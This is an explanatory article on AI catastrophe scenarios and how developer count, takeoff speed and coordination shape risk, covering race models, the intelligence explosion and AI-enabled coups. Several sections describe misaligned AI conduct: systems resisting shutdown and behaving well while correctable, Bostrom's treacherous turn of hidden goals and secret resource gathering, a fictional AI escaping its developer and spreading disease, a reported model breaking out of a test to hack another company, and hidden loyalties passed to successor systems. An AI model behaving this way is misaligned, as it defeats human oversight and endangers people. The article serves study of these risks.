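# AI catastrophe scenarios: how the number of developers, the pace of progress and coordination change the risk

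## Three variables behind the scenarios: developers, pace and coordination

An AI catastrophe scenario is a step-by-step account of how advanced AI could cause lasting harm to whole societies or to humanity, or how people could avoid it. Researchers and think tanks write these scenarios as formal models, year-by-year stories and draft international agreements. Much of the difference between them comes from three assumptions: how many frontier developers there are, how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself, and how much developers and governments coordinate. A frontier developer is a company or state project whose most capable AI is at or near the best in the world.

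### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. A scenario describes one way events could unfold and may leave open how likely that is. People turned to scenarios for AI partly because forecasting AI has gone badly. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* reviews the forecasting record. AI experts contradict one another, and their answers change when a survey rewords the question. The forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, according to one analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute later had AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) debate extinction risk for months, but their estimates did not converge.

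Scenario planners therefore test a strategy against several plausible futures. Forecasting is still useful, because if a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, planners learn which question is worth forecasting.

Scenarios can be predictions or recommendations, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written one of each. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, set out roughly what its authors expected to happen. Its successor, *AI 2040*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction".

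### Four kinds of catastrophe

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list four outcomes that a strategy for AI should avoid:

- **Misaligned takeover**, which they call loss of control: AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. Barnett and Scher think human extinction would probably follow.
- **Misuse**: people cause mass harm with AI, deliberately or through carelessness, for example by making a biological weapon.
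- **War between great powers**, in a conflict related to AI.
- **Lasting authoritarian control**: the world gets stuck under a stable global dictatorship or some similarly harmful order.

Misalignment is the gap between an AI system's goals and the goals its makers intended. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its goals in directly. The measure may poorly reflect what people want, as when a system rewarded for lowering reported crime learns to suppress the reports. The system may also learn a different goal that happened to go with high scores in training, such as gaining resources. Most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps running, so a capable misaligned system has a reason to resist shutdown and to behave well while people can still correct it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control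 from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several accounts that trace loss of control to misalignment, one of which adds self-preservation as a cause. Barnett and Scher call takeover the default result of building superintelligence soon, since nobody can yet properly inspect a system's motives, though they leave the full argument to other works. Parts of this pattern have already appeared outside the laboratory. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts how an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of a test and hack another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo expects far more ambitious failures from systems with longer-term goals.

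### What each variable changes

The number of developers affects both competition and the concentration of power. When many developers compete, each has less room for caution and safety research, more groups hold technology that others can steal or misuse, and more parties must agree to any pause. A single developer faces less of this pressure but concentrates power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of a bad lock-in as middling in a world of lightly regulated private companies. For a single US national project, they rate misuse as low and lock-in as high. They rate loss of control as high in both cases, because the national project still races other countries. These ratings are judgments, and nobody has measured the risks. An outcome is unipolar if one actor or AI system ends up with decisive power and multipolar if several do. A decisive strategic advantage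 is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower everyone else.

Pace sets how much time people have to notice a failure, find its cause and fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers already face an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities grow rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government can act too early on bad information, or wait for good information and act too late. A faster pace makes this worse. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond if the world went from basically normal to having superintelligence in only a year or two.

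The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans. A fast takeoff lasts from months to about two years, and a slow one lasts many years. Many scenarios define its start and finish using the milestones in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI that fully automates software engineering at a frontier developer |
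| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that fully automates AI research, with judgment about experiments as good as the best human researcher's |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work; the model sets the margin at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

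In several models, takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, while in others it continues to superintelligence. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, instead defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. A "three-year takeoff" can therefore mean different things in different works.

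In the AI Futures Model, the length of the takeoff depends mainly on how quickly research ideas get harder to find as developers use up the easy ones, and how quickly AI gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. If research taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress slows until the developer adds computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, estimated a 30% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

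Those odds are partly educated guesswork, since only some of the model's inputs rest on data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the assumption about whether the length of tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially could alone move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The modellers have since reduced their reliance on the task-length trend. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also lengthened the forecast takeoff somewhat by counting the time developers need to retrain models after each improvement. It made explicit that the dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so scenarios have to add the effects of coordination.

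Coordination determines whether anyone can slow down without losing ground to rivals. In *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, US officials see that they are losing control of events, but their analysts insist that if America slows alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. A company faces a similar problem with its competitors. Pacing means deliberately moving slower than full speed, by any method. A pause stops capability progress for a planned time, and a halt stops it with no fixed end. Rivals who do not trust each other also need verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping an agreement.

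### How the variables interact

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It automates its research first, and its progress speeds up tenfold. Three months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began, but by then the leader has made as much progress as it would once have made in 30 months. The leader is still three months ahead in time, but its lead in capability is ten times as large.

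The main reason to expect a fast takeoff to leave fewer actors near the frontier is that copying may not speed up as much as discovery. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the arguments about AI risk, explains that laggards normally catch up by imitating the leader, which is often easier than inventing. But copying depends on the wider economy and on human institutions, which a takeoff would probably accelerate less than AI research. A leader that gains more from using its discoveries in-house than from selling them will also keep them secret, making them harder to copy. The size of the effect is very uncertain. If copying sped up as much as discovery did, a short lead would give the leader no more advantage than it does today.

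Explosive growth alone does not determine how many actors remain. As the same project reads them, the theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect AI to improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky also expects a sudden jump in capability around the time AI reaches human level. One AI project would presumably make that jump first, so he expects one or a few systems to dominate. Christiano expects no such jump and thinks many systems of comparable power will exist side by side.

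Coordination depends on the other two variables and also affects them. A fast takeoff may reduce the number of parties an agreement needs, but it also leaves less time to reach one. Proliferation makes a joint pause harder with every additional group capable of frontier work. An agreement that slows the leaders also gives followers time to catch up. Convergence Analysis gives another reason to consider assumptions together. Someone worried about safety might prefer human-level AI in 20 years rather than five, but if alignment proved easy, the same person might reasonably prefer the shorter wait.

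### Building a set of scenarios

Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 parameters with a total of 47 possible values, which can be combined into 15,116,544 scenarios. Anyone building a usable set of scenarios has to reduce that number.

One approach is to compare the stories researchers have already told. Three properties are enough to distinguish seven prominent AI takeover stories from 2021 or earlier: whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. In the classic "brain in a box" story, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Andrew Critch's "flash economy" is about as sudden, but several systems rise together over some months and divide the Earth among themselves. Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" begins gradually, with AI spread across the economy,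 until one system pulls ahead and defeats the rest. Sudden jumps tend to involve a single system and gradual progress many, but these last two stories are plausible exceptions.

In the slower scenarios, the further the systems' goals are from what people want, the more small accidents we would expect early on, and the stronger competition would have to be for anyone to keep deploying the systems. A scenario in which people ignore repeated warnings therefore needs to include a reason why they continued. This classification includes coordination only through that competitive pressure, and it doesn't cover misuse or war.

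The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built the scenarios in *The future of AI* (2025) using morphological analysis, which involves listing uncertain assumptions, writing out every combination and removing the inconsistent ones. CFG began with 25 parameters and kept nine that it judged important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

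Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team removed implausible pairs and triplets of answers, such as a US–China arms race without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a national security priority. It grouped what remained into about ten storylines and revised them with feedback from 20 outside experts. The five scenarios that came out, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or spread out:

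- **Plateau**: AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses.
- **Big AI**: a few companies deploy capable agents and consolidate their control of the market.
- **Diplomacy**: a serious AI incident slows development.
- **Arms Race**: the US and China compete through state-backed projects.
- **Take-off**: automated research drives AI to superintelligence.

The procedure is more systematic than collecting stories, but CFG still used judgment in choosing which scenarios to drop. It dropped cases in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought them less useful to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely. It also ruled out scenarios without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone but the United States leads China by less than a year. Read literally, that includes scenarios in which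 the leading developer is Chinese. CFG assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and readers cannot infer any from how many of them end well.

### Scenario scrutiny and the pull of detail

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that advocates of a policy write out, in plausible detail, a future in which it makes the world better, checking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests. Many proposals fail this test. "Beat China" doesn't specify what the winner does in the year before China catches up. An agreement may seem workable only because its author forgot that the signatories would look for ways out. Legal liability might prevent some risky product releases, but it offers little help to a company that must choose between running an AI it does not trust and losing its lead to a rival two months behind. In the group's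 own draft scenario, the US and China agreed to a pause, but the group then realised that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it.

Passing the test shows that a policy could work in one future the author chose, and the group treats passing as a minimum requirement. The question about interests also has a weakness, because leaders sometimes act from pride or impulse. The group allows authors to write leaders who act this way if the story makes the reason explicit.

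The larger problem is that vivid detail makes a path feel probable. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic: people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. But each added detail makes a story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to come true. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being right in all of them. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. *AI 2027* tried to get the broad course of events right, but he recalled giving the particular goals it assigned to its AI systems only perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He also said that readers find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which helps explain why scenarios appeal to readers and how they can mislead them.

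A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step ends up too calm, because it leaves out shocks that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. A shock with a 3% chance of happening each month, for example, has about a two-in-three chance of happening within three years. The AI Futures Project's own remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and to favour policies that would also work in futures other than the author's best guess.

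## A race model in which more competitors means less safety

The standard formal argument that competition makes AI developers careless is a short game-theoretic model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper began as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model allows any number of teams and assumes they don't coordinate. It accounts for pace only by assuming that the first AI is powerful enough to settle the outcome.

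### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team equally.

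A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is **enmity**, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At enmity 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works. At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

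*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which later generalised the model, gives two reasons why enmity can be high. The first is that the rivals may fear each other. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The second is that the technology may give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous whoever wins.

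The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If µ is 10, dropping precautions can rarely make up for a lack of skill.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.6, so the lead is 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − 0.2, which is also what winning this way is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and that is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. Staying behind is at least as good when

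s − 0.2 ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2 ÷ e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can get without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses that upper limit. The general rule is

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.**

When enmity is 1, the leader in this example chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. When enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose complete safety.

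This rule does not include the number of teams, because the third-placed team would have to cut its safety even further than the runner-up to win and so puts no extra pressure on the leader. Additional teams raise the risk by making a close second more likely. With capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At enmity 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

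At enmity 0.5, the averages are about 42% and 67%. Five moderately hostile teams are therefore about as dangerous as two bitter enemies. These percentages are useful for comparing one race with another, but they are not estimates of the real risk, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

### When knowing less is safer

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research at the time, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

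A team that knows nothing has a 1 in n chance of winning if everyone takes the same precautions. It weighs the extra chance of winning from a small cut in safety against the extra risk if it does win, and the two balance at a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), again up to 1. A team that knows only its own capability chooses c ÷ (e × n − e + 1), so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. With µ at 1, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

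| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams do not know their own or each other's capabilities. A weak team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to take extra risks, and two evenly matched teams do not know how close they are.

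Hiding teams' capabilities from their rivals can also raise or lower the risk, depending on the race. In the table, public knowledge is never worse than private knowledge, and at enmity 0.5 it is better. When skill matters more, private knowledge is safer. For two teams with enmity 1 and µ at 4, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing, about 8% if each knows only its own capability, and about 23% if everything is public. When knowledge is private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When knowledge is public, the danger comes from a close finish between the top two teams. As µ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish.

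For the same reason, adding teams occasionally reduces the risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At enmity 0.5 with µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. With public capabilities, the same change raises it from about 10% to 22%. When capabilities are public, extra teams never reduce the risk, though each adds less risk than the one before. With enmity and µ both at 1, the third team adds about eight percentage points and the tenth adds about one.

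### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied two states racing for a dangerous military technology, in which the better performer only probably wins. If one state's performance (its capability minus its safety) is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the **decisiveness** of the race. With a performance gap of 0.1, the state in front wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

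As luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches lead ÷ enmity, which confirms the original rule. It also fills a gap in the original argument, because without luck that level of safety is only the safest of several stable outcomes. A runner-up that is sure to lose isn't affected by its own choice of safety, so it might take no precautions, and the leader would then have to limit its safety to the size of its lead. Even a small chance of an upset rules out the other outcomes, because the runner-up then has to care how safe its own AI would be.

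More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small cut in safety brings a larger chance of winning. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is higher. Two states that know they are nearly level cut safety drastically in a decisive race, but they quickly restore it as luck becomes more important. States that privately know they are weak keep taking risks for longer. The 2013 paper's warning against openness therefore applies mainly to late, predictable stages of research, and even there the difference can be small. With no luck involved, the original formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases at these values.

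Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily and pressed ahead despite a physicist's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then. Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the US learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show how the mechanisms could work, but they are weak evidence that the mechanisms are common, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

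### One winner and one round

Models built differently also link more competitors to greater danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) likewise finds that, in a model calibrated to a takeoff scenario, each company races harder when there are more companies.

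The 2013 model counts only the winner's precautions, which probably understates the risk, because a losing team may run dangerous tests before the race ends. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. If the two sides contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 1, safety in the no-information case can fall by half. They also found that when one state is less concerned about disaster, its rival takes fewer precautions.

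The assumption of a single round matters more, because it rules out any response to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the danger from getting ahead of that knowledge is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, restraint is stable without any agreement, because each firm has profits to lose in a disaster. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. This is a strong argument for openness, and a one-round model cannot capture it.

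Competition can even make firms too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release an AI early or test it first. A large first-mover advantage can lead both to release too soon. But if testing is imprecise and the two systems are likely to share the same flaws, each firm may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. This waiting depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system after its first failure, so the result gives little reassurance about irreversible disasters.

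*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in repeated races. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum that varied between groups. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

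The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. They also chose it more often when behind, as weaker teams do in the model, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment could not show whether people take fewer risks when everyone shares the danger.

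### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. For real companies, the clearest loss is time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, so competition has not eliminated precautions, though there is little evidence on how well those measures work over time.

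Safety training can also make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which training on human feedback weakened translation and reading comprehension, and another in which larger safety gains came with larger losses in general ability. The survey defines the tax as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss.

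Newer results support the later survey. In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise and refuse harmful requests while practising mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. At each step, their method removes any part of the safety change that conflicts with the change that would improve reasoning. Models of up to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning ability, so one kind of safety need not make a model less capable. But developers must still spend time checking for hidden goals, and computing power used for safety research can't be used to make models more capable.

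In the race model, if complete safety slows a team down only half as much, the leader can take twice as much safety with the same lead, up to the maximum. When capabilities are public, halving this slowdown has exactly the same effect as halving enmity. In that case, with enmity and µ both at 1, either change lowers the average chance of disaster from 67% to 42% for two teams and from 83% to 67% for five. Safety methods that slow development less could therefore reduce the danger even between rivals who remain hostile.

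### Mergers and agreements

The teams in the model cannot merge or make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend both. Under their rule for public capabilities, the effect of a merger depends on which teams merge. Suppose there are five teams, with enmity and µ both at 1. If the leader absorbs the runner-up, the third team becomes its nearest rival. The leader's average lead doubles, and the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 67%, even if the merged team is no more capable than the leader was alone. A merger between two trailing teams doesn't change the risk unless it produces a stronger runner-up, which makes the race more dangerous. The model leaves out the concentration of power that mergers bring.

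When capabilities are public, the most capable team wins the race, and it would also win if every team chose complete safety. The case for an agreement is strong because cutting corners adds risk without changing the winner. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team's expected payoff before it learns its capability is one sixth in the race and one half under complete safety. But once the leader adopts complete safety, a runner-up whose capability gap to the leader is smaller than the enmity gains by cutting its own safety just enough to overtake. An agreement therefore needs either enforcement or a change in what the teams stand to gain.

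The leader can change the incentives by offering something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Some of these pacts are self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping them. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the rivals are.

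Another way to make the race safer is to shrink the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the firms pledge half the prize, and they consider money going to the chosen causes 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to about 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. Firms often gain from joining, especially in dangerous races, because a smaller share of a successful outcome can be worth more than a larger share of one that will probably fail. The arrangement takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to make it pay.

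## One developer pulls far ahead in a fast takeoff

The race model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the outcome, and the best-known catastrophe scenario describes how that could happen. In this scenario, AI takes over improving AI, progress speeds up, and within months one project is so far ahead that nobody can stop it or the system it has built. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the consequences in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a bleaker version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Coordination plays little part because events move faster than governments can negotiate.

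### How AI research could feed on itself

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains an AI that can do much of its researchers' work, such as writing code, proposing experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The developer runs many copies of this AI on its own chips, day and night.
3. The copies find better training methods, so the same chips can now produce a more capable AI or run more copies of the old one.
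4. The improved AI joins the research, and the next round begins with a stronger workforce.

A round needs no new chips or factories, which take years to build, so it could take months or even weeks. Bostrom described the process with a simple ratio:

**rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.**

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in its ability increases the effort put into the next gain.

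The loop may still fade out, because later ideas are harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) reduced the question to r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. With r at 1, every doubling takes six months, and with r at 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months. A later Forethought model used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

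Running more copies of an AI could have much the same effect as making it more intelligent. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google DeepMind paper in which the number of copies of a human-level AI starts at 1,000 and grows tenfold each year. After five years there are 100 million, thinking far faster than people and sharing what they know. The paper would count such a collective as superintelligent even if no single copy surpassed a human expert, but it also lists six obstacles that could slow the process.

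### Why speed favours a single winner

When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Suppose one developer is six months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by six doublings, or a factor of 64.

Suppose capability is the amount of useful work an AI does per chip, the leader owns 5% of the world's AI chips, and everyone else is six months behind. At the slower pace, the leader has about 10% of the world's AI labour. At the faster pace, it has 77%, more than three times as much as everyone else combined. These figures assume that followers do not catch up by copying. As explained earlier, copying may speed up less than discovery does.

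Bostrom compared past races for strategic technologies and found that the runner-up usually arrived a few months to a few years after the leader. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. If gaps in AI are similar, a takeoff lasting days would almost certainly be over before a second project began its own. Bostrom was less sure about a takeoff lasting months or years, which he called "moderate" and most current authors call fast. He thought either one project or several could end up in the lead.

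To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a project with more AI labour has to turn that labour into something that overpowers opponents, such as control of their computer networks, new weapons or a much larger industrial base. Some of these require physical work that takes time. The project also has to be willing to act. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and never used it to take over the world. Bostrom gave several reasons why a human organisation might hold back, including doubt that the attempt would work, disagreement among its members and moral limits. He thought an AI with a single goal and a good estimate of its chances might have none of these reasons.

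### An AI that takes power for itself

In a misaligned takeover, the AI gains the project's lead over other developers. In Bostrom's account, the system behaves well while it is weak. As it improves, it works out that its goals differ from its makers' and hides this. It gathers resources in secret and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this change the **treacherous turn**. Good behaviour in testing is therefore poor evidence of safety, because a hostile system waiting for its chance would behave like a cooperative one.

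Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable is well short of superintelligence when it copies itself out of the company's control. It acquires money, works through people who do not know what they are working for, and spreads an engineered disease that leaves a weakened humanity dependent on AI. It makes itself superintelligent only later. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a real takeover would happen, but their story shows that one might begin before recursive improvement has gone very far.

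Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that the methods for controlling an AI that can overpower humanity must work the first time, in conditions that no earlier test has reproduced. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault, but such an AI allows no second attempt. People who are more hopeful reply that developers can practise on systems only slightly weaker. How much this helps depends on the pace of progress. If each generation is a little stronger than the last and researchers have a year to study it, what they learn should carry over fairly well. If they have two weeks, they will have to rely on AI to check AI, and the AI doing the checking may have the same flaw. The gap in testing is real, but the near-certainty in the book's title also depends on the claim that present training methods will almost never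 produce the intended goals.

### People who control an obedient AI

The second catastrophe requires alignment to succeed, at least in the narrow sense that the AI does what its controllers want. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

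*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A few insiders at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a system that customers and governments then install. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use its skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design against people who have nothing comparable. A fast takeoff with one leader makes the third much easier, because that is when the gap between the best AI and everyone else's is widest.

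*How an AI Company CEO Could Quietly Take Over the World* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes the second route. In this scenario, the CEO of the leading company secretly has its AI trained to be loyal to the CEO personally. The AI helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. The systems that would normally check for such a flaw already have it. Government and military offices adopt the AI because it is the best available, and the CEO gains control without an open coup.

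Such a plot succeeds only if the first people to plant the loyalty keep quiet, the training works as intended, and no outsider with independent tools examines the system. To make these conditions harder to meet, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, independent auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. A method that only makes AI more obedient reduces the danger of misaligned takeover but not the danger of such a plot, which it may even increase.

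### The argument over a single project

Some people think a single project would be safer than competing companies. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people on all cognitive tasks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government might run one. The government might not need to nationalise anything, because a law on defence production may let the president direct computing power to the project and deprive private competitors of it. Lawyers dispute how far that law reaches.

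Merging the domestic frontier developers would end the race between them. In the race model, a leader that absorbs its nearest rival widens its lead and can put more effort into safety. If a merged project were six months ahead of any foreign one while capability doubled monthly, it could stop for three months to study a worrying system and still be ahead by a factor of 8. A government could also better protect the project from theft, which would wipe out the lead that gives it time for such pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

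In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) tentatively argued against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several companies can expose or resist one another's abuses, and customers can switch between them, whereas one secret project would leave a handful of people in control of the country's strongest AI. They thought the effects on racing and security could go either way. A national project might frighten China into racing harder, and it would give spies one very valuable target. Pooling chips could also speed up the takeoff, which would use up some of the time the merger was meant to provide.

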